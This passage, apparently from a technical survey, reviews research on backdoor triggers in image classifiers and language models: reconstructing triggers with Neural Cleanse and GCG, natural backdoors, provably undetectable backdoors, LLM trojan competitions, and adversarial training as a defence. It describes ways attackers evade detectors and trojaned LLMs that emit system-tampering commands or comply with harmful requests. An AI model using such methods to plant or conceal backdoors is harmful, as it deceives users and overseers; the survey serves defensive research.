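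Karayalçin and colleagues saw the same thing in transformers after 15 steps of PGD, and reported that 20% to 50% of pictures usually returned to their true class. Their detailed counts show a wider range. On CIFAR-10, the share was 60% to 71% for BadNets, blended triggers, WaNet and SSBA, but only 13% to 30% for TrojanNN. On CIFAR-100, it was 18% to 33% for the six backdoors other than TrojanNN. The TrojanNN figures for CIFAR-100 differ between the main results and the appendix. Even 18% is far above the roughly 1% expected by chance with 100 classes.

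PGD seems to partly undo the trigger's effect inside the network. In the CIFAR-10 transformers with 10% of the data poisoned, among pictures that returned to their true class, PGD moved the layer 7 activations roughly opposite to the backdoor direction for WaNet (average similarity −0.81) and SSBA (−0.85). For BadNets, the average similarity was only −0.19 at layer 7 but −0.92 at layer 11.

Pictures that ended up in another wrong class had moved against the direction almost as strongly, averaging −0.75 for WaNet and −0.82 for SSBA at layer 7. Cancelling the backdoor's effect therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer. The perturbation also damages the picture's own features, and the trigger may hide some of them.

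## Can one tell from a finished model or its data whether a trigger was planted?

Researchers can measure the backdoor direction only if they know the trigger. A company that downloads a trained classifier has the weights and perhaps some correctly labelled pictures, but it doesn't know the trigger, if there is one, and has no clean version of the model to compare it with. Retraining the model would allow stronger tests. If the company can't retrain it, a common method is to search for a pattern that works like a trigger and then decide from the pattern's properties whether someone planted it.

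### Searching for the smallest patch

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) base *Neural Cleanse* on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. If a small sticker makes a model label any road sign "speed limit", the smallest change that gives every sign that label can't be larger than the sticker. They expect the smallest such change to be much larger for a class without a backdoor.

They describe a patch with two arrays. One, Δ, holds the patch's colours, and the other, the mask m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The patched picture is

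x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with a mask value of 1 takes the patch's colour, and one with a value of 0 keeps its own. For each class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σ J(θ, x′, t) + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over a set of clean pictures and |m| is the total of all the mask values. The first term rewards the label t and the second rewards small patches. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch sends more than 99% of the pictures to t.

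The search produces one patch size for each class, and a simple outlier rule then looks for a size that is abnormally small:

1. Find the median patch size.
2. Find how far each class's size is from that median, and take the median of these distances.
3. Multiply the result by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. Divide each class's distance from the median size by this number to get its anomaly index.
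5. Flag any class with a smaller-than-median patch and an index above 2.

Suppose the patch sizes for ten classes are 12, 60, 66, 70, 74, 76, 80, 84, 90 and 96. The median is 75, the median distance from it is 9, and 9 × 1.4826 is about 13.3. The first class is 63 below the median, so its index is 4.7 and the rule flags it. If its patch size were 50 instead, the index would be 1.9 and the class would pass, however well the trigger worked.

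Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that classify digits, road signs or faces. In four, the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture. The other two used triggers from an earlier attack, which covered 7% and were designed to activate chosen neurons. The highest index was above 3 in all six models and below 2 in their clean counterparts. In four of the six, the rule flagged only the planted target. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor, and in another model with 2,622 classes, it wrongly flagged one class.

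The reconstructed patches differed from the planted triggers. Those for the white squares were in the same corner but 8% to 70% smaller. Those for the two triggers designed around neurons were in a different part of the picture, looked different, and were only 9% and 16% of the original size. Wang and colleagues found that these patches activated the same neurons as the planted triggers, though about half as strongly, so they may be alternative triggers for the same backdoor. But the comparison used the second-to-last layer, where the similarity may only reflect that both produce the same label.

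### The search is also an attack

Neural Cleanse's search is a targeted universal-perturbation attack. It differs from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method mainly in limiting how much of the picture changes instead of how far each pixel value moves. Its objective has no term for poisoning, so the search can also find working patches for a clean model.

In the cat-and-dog classifier, poisoning gave the corner pixel a weight of 3, so the search can get the cat that scores −0.5 labeled a dog by brightening that pixel alone. In the clean classifier, where the other weights are ±0.01, the search has to change more than 50 values by their full range. It succeeds on both classifiers, and only the size of the patch differs.

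The verdict is therefore reliable only if planted triggers are smaller than natural ones, and an attacker can use a larger trigger. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in their road-sign classifier, the rule stopped working once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, because the reconstructed patch was then about as large as those for clean classes. The limit was 18% for the digit classifier and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

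An attacker can also evade the rule by planting many backdoors. When more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had backdoors, small patches were no longer unusual enough for the rule to flag, even though the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's poisoned training code can also train the model to evade a particular detection method, by adding a third term to the loss alongside those for the ordinary task and the backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods that look for a fixed pattern of pixels fail on other kinds of trigger, such as a change in the picture's style.

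### Small triggers in clean models

The assumption can also fail because a clean model has a small natural trigger. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that Neural Cleanse often misses such triggers. Neural Cleanse adjusts a mask and the colours at the same time. The two are multiplied together, so the search tends to get stuck on patches that are larger than necessary. The paper's search drops the mask and gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening, with a penalty that encourages most pixels to stay as they are.

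They ran Neural Cleanse and their own search on a normally trained ImageNet model, looking for a pattern that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse's pattern changed 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of new turtle pictures. The pattern from their own search changed 822 pixels, about 1.6% of the picture, and worked on 70%. A method adapted from universal perturbations, which could change each value by at most 8/255, changed about 50,000 pixels and worked on 2%.

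Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for such patterns more widely. They searched 56 normally trained models, mostly image and text classifiers downloaded from the internet, for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of planted backdoor. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

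In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that nobody had planted made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single class. Its size alone does not distinguish it from a planted trigger, since it is slightly smaller than the 24 by 24 square that Wang and colleagues planted in a face recogniser whose pictures have the same dimensions. The outlier rule compares classes within one model, so the natural patch would cause a false alarm only if the other classes needed much larger patches.

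Natural triggers took other forms. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a text classifier's label for 90% of test reviews. A trigger whose position and pattern depended on the picture made another image classifier label every cat image tested as a bird. Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. The scanning paper gives the hypothetical example of a face dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses, so the model identifies anyone wearing them as that person.

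Tao and colleagues call all these patterns natural backdoors. They require one transformation to work on most inputs without changing what a person sees, and they deliberately ignore whether anyone planted the response. They distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations because those, in their original form, change pixels only faintly and have no chosen target. But both belong in the same category under the counterfactual definition, since planting contributed nothing to either.

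*Pick your Poison* (2023) directly connects reconstructed triggers to universal perturbations. It describes a trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for a class nobody had poisoned, and that worked almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10's aeroplane class, the reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane. A real backdoor can also be missed, because the patches reconstructed from a backdoored model may stand out no more than those from a clean one. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest anomaly index of 0.81 for a backdoored model and 1.32 for a clean one.

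For a company deciding whether to use a model, a natural trigger may be as worrying as a planted one, because an attacker can exploit either. The difference matters more to someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model or whether a new poisoning method had any effect.

### When the trigger is a natural feature

Examining the training data may not reveal whether a trigger was planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a true label, so it's unclear why a detector should flag it.

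Data that no one has altered can also contain triggers. ImageNet has a tennis ball class, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model label it "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, antlers have a similar effect for the deer class. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no one can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data without assumptions about how natural pictures vary or how the attack works. Every method for detecting poisoned data therefore relies on such an assumption, stated or not. Some methods assume that the network's activations on poisoned examples differ from those on clean ones. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a method makes can try to design an attack that violates it.

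Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any property that an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature, from models trained on exactly k other examples that have it. The output is a margin, which is high when the model strongly favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature is

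s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more training example with the feature changes the output. For a rare breed of dog, one more picture helps a lot, but for a common feature such as grass it barely matters. If p training examples carry the trigger, the assumption is that no other feature found in exactly p examples is as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues compare the strengths at k = αp, where α is the share of the dataset used to train each model.

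This assumption is harder for an attacker to avoid because it follows partly from the attack's success. If the trigger does nothing without the poison, g(0) is low, and if the attack works, g(p) is high, so g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. A feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a detector to prefer the weaker one. The argument is less convincing for positive triggers, because their g(0) is already fairly high.

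To measure a feature's strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. Then, for each picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which examples it was trained on. In these formulas, each poisoned example makes the model more likely to give the other poisoned examples their false label. The detector therefore looks for the group of examples that most strongly reinforce one another's labels. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the linear formulas are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a sufficient margin. Finding this group is computationally intractable in general, so they run an approximate search many times and score each example by how often it appears in the results.

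The researchers tested eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Before the defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of pictures with the trigger. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring examples, usually 10% of the dataset, and retrained the models. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose to between 83% and 85%, within a percentage point of accuracy on clean pictures. The defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

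In one of the eight settings, the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the data poisoned, adding more poisoned examples to a random half of the dataset hardly changed the output, probably because the backdoor was already fully learned. A strong trigger therefore had a measured strength of about zero. The proof shows that g must rise steeply somewhere, but not necessarily where the researchers measure it. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves solved the problem.

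These results show that the method can find poisoned examples when a trigger is present, but not that it can detect whether there is a trigger. The procedure always removes a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores, so it would also remove examples from a clean dataset, which has a strongest feature too.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can detect

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument does not rule out a better assumption that would expose every trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, provided that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve. Their attacker trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key that makes it possible to change the model's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

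One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme lets anyone check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The attacker takes an honestly trained classifier and adds a component that checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the honest classifier's. Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

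"Undetectable" here means that someone who can only send the model inputs and read its answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest classifier. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the component that checks signatures.

A second construction withstands such an inspection, but it applies only to certain models whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden structure. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly drawn weights, even given the complete model and its training data. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer.

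The result also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. Suppose an honestly trained model resists small perturbations. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a model that no efficient test can distinguish from it, but in which every input has an adversarial example. If the honest model passes an efficient robustness test, the backdoored one will almost always pass too.

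### Strings that force a chosen output

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nobody can shift a token by 8/255, so gradient-guided attacks on these models replace tokens instead. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, looks for a string that makes the model produce a chosen output:

1. Start with any string of tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen output with respect to each possible token at each position.
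3. For each position, list the replacements that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
4. Try a random selection of these and measure the loss exactly.
5. Make the best replacement and go back to step 2.

Like Neural Cleanse's search, GCG cannot show whether anyone planted a response. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested whether such methods could recover planted strings. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers fine-tuned two sizes of the language model Pythia to give 100 harmful outputs, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers.

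In one example, a harmless sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a command that tampers with a computer's system files. A user who let the model operate a terminal could run the command unintentionally.

The organisers scored how closely the output matched the target when the model received an entrant's string. They also scored recall, which compared the entrants' strings with the planted ones by counting shared sequences of words.

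Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, report that their team, which won one of the tracks, found strings that produced every target output. Their official scores were 97% and 98% because of a technical difference between their system and the organisers'. But no entrant identified the planted triggers. The best recall was at most 17%, while random text scores about 14% to 16% because it shares some words with the real triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) gives similar figures and suggests, without testing it, that the gap between finding a working string and finding the planted one will grow with model size.

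The entrants failed despite having more information than most defenders. They had the target outputs, some of the triggers, and the original model from before the triggers were planted. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real attacker would provide none of this. Citing a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, they add that recovering triggers might then be impossible. They think detecting that someone has corrupted a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition didn't test this.

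They also investigated why the search missed the planted strings. If a planted string were the best way to produce its output, a search that started there would not move to another string. In the smaller of the two models used for the final test, GCG stayed at about a third of the planted triggers and moved from the rest to nearby strings that made the output even more likely. In an earlier version of the model, which the organisers had trained less thoroughly against such searches, it stayed at only 5.5%. A method that looks for the string with the strongest effect will therefore miss most of the planted ones.

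The other strings may still have been related to the planting. Straznickas and colleagues found that a planted trigger for one output was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for an unrelated output. Sometimes the search took only one to three steps. They suspect that the planting had linked the triggers inside the model. If so, some strings the competition counted as unintended may have been alternative triggers for the planted backdoors. Running the same search on the original model would help separate these from ordinary adversarial strings.

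*Finding Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Aligned LLMs* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition whose organisers supplied five versions of a chat model, each with a different planted string that makes it comply with harmful requests. Some entrants compared the versions' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model, and concentrated their search on the tokens whose embeddings differed most. This helps to find tokens that the planting has changed, but someone with a single suspect model can't do it.

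### Separating planted strings from accidental ones

More recent methods have recovered planted strings from a single model, but in narrower settings. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a trigger one token at a time and rejects candidates whose activations resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for language models that act as classifiers, answering with one of a fixed set of labels.

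Their main example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They poisoned 0.5% of its training data so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" makes it output "positive". They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each one pushes negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective", "adept" and "proficient" topped the list, while "seriously" came 830th. Words of praise have this effect in a clean model too, so they hide the planted word. Excluding every token that the model classifies as positive doesn't help, because it would also exclude "seriously", which the poisoned model gives at least a 98% probability of being positive on its own.

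Li and colleagues instead look at how a candidate z changes the activations. If φ(x) stands for a layer's activations on review x, adding z shifts them by φ(x + z) − φ(x). For a word like "adept", this shift points from negative reviews towards real positive ones. The planted phrase gets the same label by a different route, and its shift points slightly away from them. The search therefore minimises

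J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low when the candidate works well. C(z) is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's shift and the direction from a review of another class to a review of the target class. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" therefore falls from first to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises to second.

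To choose λ and the layer, the researchers plant a second, known trigger in copies of the suspect model and see which settings expose it. They don't need a clean model or the original training data.

They tested the method on a model that sorts questions into seven topics. The table shows how many planted tokens each search recovered across ten poisoned models. "Universal adversarial triggers" is Wallace and colleagues' attack on ordinary models, used here to find planted triggers.

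| Search method | "Tell me seriously", clean-label | "Tell me seriously", dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same without C(z) | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The method also identified the right target class in nine or ten of every ten poisoned models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty C(z), it flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target in a poisoned one. This is good evidence that the penalty separates planted strings from accidental ones, though the comparison covers only two triggers, both very short. The search is also slow, taking 1,400 minutes on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches over embeddings instead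 of real tokens takes 20 minutes, but it detects a backdoor without recovering the trigger phrase.

Neural Cleanse relies on a planted trigger being small, whereas this method relies on the trigger not resembling the target class. Li and colleagues tested the second assumption by planting positive triggers in other models, which classify sentiment. The method still detected the backdoor in all ten models when the trigger was the word "magnificent", but in none when it was "fabulous magnificent".

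However, the backdoor from the second attack spread to much of the vocabulary of praise. Other words of praise, which nobody had planted, changed a median of 42% of labels, compared with 13% in models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". This makes planted and natural triggers harder to tell apart, even for someone who knows what the attacker did.

The same approach can work when the model writes longer answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies it to backdoors that make a model's responses longer, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. It recovered 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously", depending on the model and dataset. It also recovered 14 to 19 of the 20 tokens of "Briefly", while the comparison method recovered none. Here too, the defender looks for one particular kind of behaviour. Li and colleagues describe finding triggers for arbitrary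 outputs as the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

Knowing more about the output can also narrow the search. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) reports that a search method called SODA recovered some planted triggers in under 1,000 steps when it had the model's logits, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token. Many strings can make a model write the same sentence, but far fewer will reproduce all of its scores. A defender would need to have recorded those scores while someone was using the trigger.

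## Does a defence against one attack protect against the other?

A model that resists every change within a perturbation budget must also resist any trigger that fits within that budget. Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a model against perturbations, might therefore be expected to stop backdoors too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, state the idea as a proposition about pictures from outside the target class. Let R_adv be the share of these pictures on which some allowed perturbation makes the model err, and R_bd the share that the trigger sends to the target class. If adding the trigger always counts as an allowed perturbation, then

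R_bd ≤ R_adv

because any picture on which the trigger succeeds is also one on which some allowed change succeeds.

This bound is weak in practice. Mądry and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network still misclassified 54.2% of pictures under twenty steps of PGD, so a trigger within the budget could still succeed about half the time under this bound. Many triggers also exceed the budget. A lit corner pixel or a Post-it note on a real stop sign can shift a pixel value by its full range. Other triggers, such as a mention of Ed Wood in a film review, involve no perturbation at all.

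The proposition also describes a finished model without explaining how to get one from poisoned data. Adversarial training relies on the labels in the training set. If a cat picture with a lit corner is falsely labelled "dog", the model learns to classify that picture and everything near it as "dog".

### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. The trigger was a small sticker in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They put it on 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class (half of that class on CIFAR-10), and left the labels correct. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they didn't strengthen the trigger with gradients, so that this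 step wouldn't interfere with the adversarial training.

In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

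Adversarial training also made weaker versions of the attack more successful. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the sticker's success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%. The success rate of a single-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness didn't help either. Weng and colleagues tried interval bound propagation, which computes how far any change within the budget could move a network's outputs and trains the network to keep the correct class highest under all such changes. On MNIST, the network provably kept the right label on 84.1% of test pictures, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. Both figures can hold only if the sticker exceeds the budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 100%, although the network's clean accuracy was only 50.8%.

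Weng and colleagues attribute the trade-off to adversarially trained networks' greater reliance on robust features, which small perturbations can't erase. They compared saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people also recognise. A sticker that appears only with the target class is a robust feature, so an adversarially trained network readily learns it.

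In the cat-and-dog classifier, a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can dim the lit corner only from 1 to 0.97, so a corner with a weight of 3 still contributes 2.9. The perturbation also makes the classifier learn the corner faster. For example, it can lower the score of a dog with a lit corner from +2 to about +1. This steepens the slope of the loss with respect to the corner's weight from −0.12 to about −0.25, so a training step raises that weight about twice as much. Turner and colleagues perturbed their poisoned pictures to get this effect, but here the defender's own perturbation produces it.

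One trigger in the study fits the explanation less well. It sets the blue values in a small region to zero, and Weng and colleagues call it non-robust from a human point of view, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Setting a blue value to zero can change it by far more than 8/255, so the trigger's success probably depends on the size of the change, not on whether people notice it. Factors other than robustness can also make a trigger easier to learn. A CIFAR-10 network with added denoising layers but no adversarial training had no resistance to PGD, and the sticker worked on it 99.6% of the time.

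The same study tested two filters that look for poisoned training pictures by their unusual activations. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, 50.1% of the pictures removed by one filter and 48.2% of those removed by the other were poisoned. Removing pictures from the target class at random would have done as well, because half of them were poisoned. Neural Cleanse, however, repaired models better after adversarial training. For a complex watermark trigger, the attack's success rate after repair was 1.2% on an adversarially trained network and 39.3% on a normally trained one. The training method may not account for the whole difference, because the normally trained networks in these comparisons had dirty-label backdoors and the adversarially trained ones had clean-label backdoors.

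### Which triggers does adversarial training stop?

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the trade-off but found that it doesn't always hold. They tested a checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and Turner and colleagues' attack. When they limited how much each pixel could change, the success rate rose with the budget until the patch worked 100% of the time at 12/255, then fell to almost zero at 16/255. They therefore call the earlier finding incomplete. But the larger budget also reduced accuracy on clean pictures to about 70%. It isn't obvious why this budget stops the attack, because a change of 16/255 can't erase a high-contrast patch.

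Spatial adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, which distorts a small pattern such as the patch. It cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.03% with a smaller loss of accuracy, leaving clean accuracy at 84.21%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 44.98%, so using the gradient to choose the movements does strengthen the defence.

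The results were reversed for triggers spread over the whole picture. When the trigger was a blended cartoon, spatial training left the attack's success rate at about 80%, while training with perturbations of up to 4/255 per value cut it from 98.47% to 4.56%. In the cat-and-dog classifier, a perturbation of 8/255 can cancel a trigger that shifts every value by 4/255, or even leave the reverse pattern in its place, so the model can't rely on the trigger during training. This explanation is only approximate for real blends, which can shift some values by more than the training budget.

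A defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the method lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. They also designed an attack specifically to defeat adversarial training, but it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack's success rate never reached 50% even against ordinary training.

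False labels don't change which triggers survive adversarial training. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) ran standard adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 data in which 10% of the pictures carried a trigger and a false label. The BadNets patch still worked 100% of the time, while the success rate fell to 3.37% for a blended trigger and 3.61% for WaNet. False labels do help explain why adversarial training makes a backdoor worse in only some studies. A patch with false labels already works almost every time after ordinary training, so its success rate has little room to rise, whereas Weng and colleagues' clean-label sticker had more room because it started at 64.1%.

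At least one backdoor with a faint, widespread trigger survives adversarial training, which usually defeats such triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, whose trigger is a universal perturbation. Adversarial training made three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 much more accurate under PGD attack, but it didn't lower Grond's success rate.

### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

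Adversarial examples are more useful against patch triggers when the defender has a finished model and some pictures without the trigger. In progressive backdoor erasing, Mu and colleagues attack the backdoored model with untargeted perturbations, then fine-tune it on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. They expect this to work because they found that these perturbations affect the model's internal activity much as the trigger does. Fine-tuning would then teach the model to ignore the trigger, and the data would contain no mislabelled pictures to reinforce the backdoor.

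The type of perturbation budget should matter, because a limit on Euclidean length lets the perturbation brighten the corner of the cat-and-dog classifier's input image far more than a limit of 8/255 per value does. Training on the cat image with the brighter corner, labelled "cat", pushes the corner's weight down about four times as hard.

If the defender has no clean pictures, the method repairs the model in rounds, using a small sample of the poisoned training data. After each round, it compares the original and repaired models' outputs on every picture in the sample. The pictures whose outputs differ most are probably poisoned, so the next round leaves them out. Niu and colleagues added a second filter, averaged the models from successive rounds, and trained the model to unlearn the pictures the filters caught. Of 500 poisoned pictures in the sample, the original filter caught 455 to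 483, depending on the backdoor, and the combined filters caught at least 499.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after repair. Before repair, all the rates were between 98.96% and 100%. The two fine-tuning methods used clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set. The other two methods used a random 10% of the poisoned training set.

| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on adversarial examples | Progressive erasing | Niu and colleagues' extension |
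|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.53% | 1.09% | 3.41% | 1.44% |
| Blended | 11.31% | 0.93% | 1.15% | 0.55% |
| SIG | 4.14% | 1.39% | 3.53% | 0.31% |
| Input-Aware | 8.77% | 1.12% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| WaNet | 12.80% | 0.46% | 0.83% | 0.76% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 93% with adversarial fine-tuning, but fell as low as 87.91% with progressive erasing. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in the trigger's success on CIFAR-10, so these results are weak evidence of whether the perturbations resemble the trigger. A test on ten ImageNet classes provides stronger evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning left the BadNets trigger working 95.84% of the time and fine-tuning on adversarial examples cut this to 1.69%.

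Wei and colleagues argue that most adversarial examples don't help remove a backdoor. When they repaired a Tiny ImageNet model with plain adversarial training, accuracy dropped significantly and the backdoor's success rate fluctuated. They sort the repaired model's adversarial examples by whether the original backdoored model gives them the same wrong label, a different wrong label or the right one. If the trigger works on a picture both before and after the repair, both models give the triggered picture the target label. Only adversarial examples that get the same wrong label from both models can therefore expose what is left of the backdoor on such pictures.

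This gives a tighter bound than R_adv. Suppose the trigger originally worked on all 100 test pictures. PGD can now fool the repaired model on 60 of them, but it can make the original and repaired models give the same wrong label on only 20. The trigger can then succeed on at most 20, provided it lies within the budget and PGD has found every weakness. Shared adversarial unlearning alternates between searching for these shared examples and training the repaired model to classify them correctly, or at least differently from the original. Unlike I-BAU, the defence that Zeng and colleagues tried on Narcissus, it doesn't assume that one pattern activates the backdoor on every picture. Wei and colleagues compared it with six other defences against seven attacks and report comparable or better results.

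### Finding poisoned pictures by attacking them

A defender who still has the training data can use PGD to look for the poison directly. Yin and colleagues build on their finding that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered picture than of a clean one:

1. Train a model on all the data, poison included.
2. Run PGD on every training picture, and record how many steps it takes to change the label and what the new label is.
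3. Rank the pictures by number of steps, after adjusting for how small their gradients are, and treat the top 20% as suspect.
4. Give each suspect picture the new label that PGD produced, which is often the true one, and retrain.
5. If accuracy collapses in the first few epochs, the suspect group contains too many clean pictures, so shrink it by two percentage points and try again.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the defence reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.73% to 0.33%, and clean accuracy from 87.02% to 85.31%. PGD's labels worked only slightly better than random labels for the suspect pictures, which gave an average success rate of 1.26% and lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.75 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from breaking the link to the target label.

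Zhao and Wressnegger's method also filters out pictures that resist perturbation, but it doesn't try to catch every poisoned one. They train an ordinary model, perturb the pictures with five steps of BIM and a budget of 2/255, and discard those whose loss stays low. They then adversarially train a new model on the rest with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. CLB is Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which poisoned 5% of the data, and the other backdoors poisoned 10%.

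| Backdoor | Poison left after filtering | Success: filtering only | Success: adversarial training only | Success: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| TrojanNN | 0.06% | 1.56% | 100.00% | 1.44% |
| CLB | 0.00% | 0.63% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| Input-Aware | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 10.49% | 100.00% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
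| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

The two steps make up for each other's weaknesses almost completely. Neither step alone stops Input-Aware, but together they do, because filtering leaves enough poison for the backdoor to survive ordinary training but too little for it to survive adversarial training. The final models classify 47.15% of pictures correctly under PGD on average, so the defence protects against both backdoors and adversarial perturbations. However, it lowers clean accuracy to 82.90%, while the four other training-time defences that Zhao and Wressnegger tested averaged between 88% and 92%. It is also less effective when a lot of the data is poisoned. With 20% of the data poisoned by WaNet, the trigger worked 14.28% of the time and accuracy fell to 72.17%.

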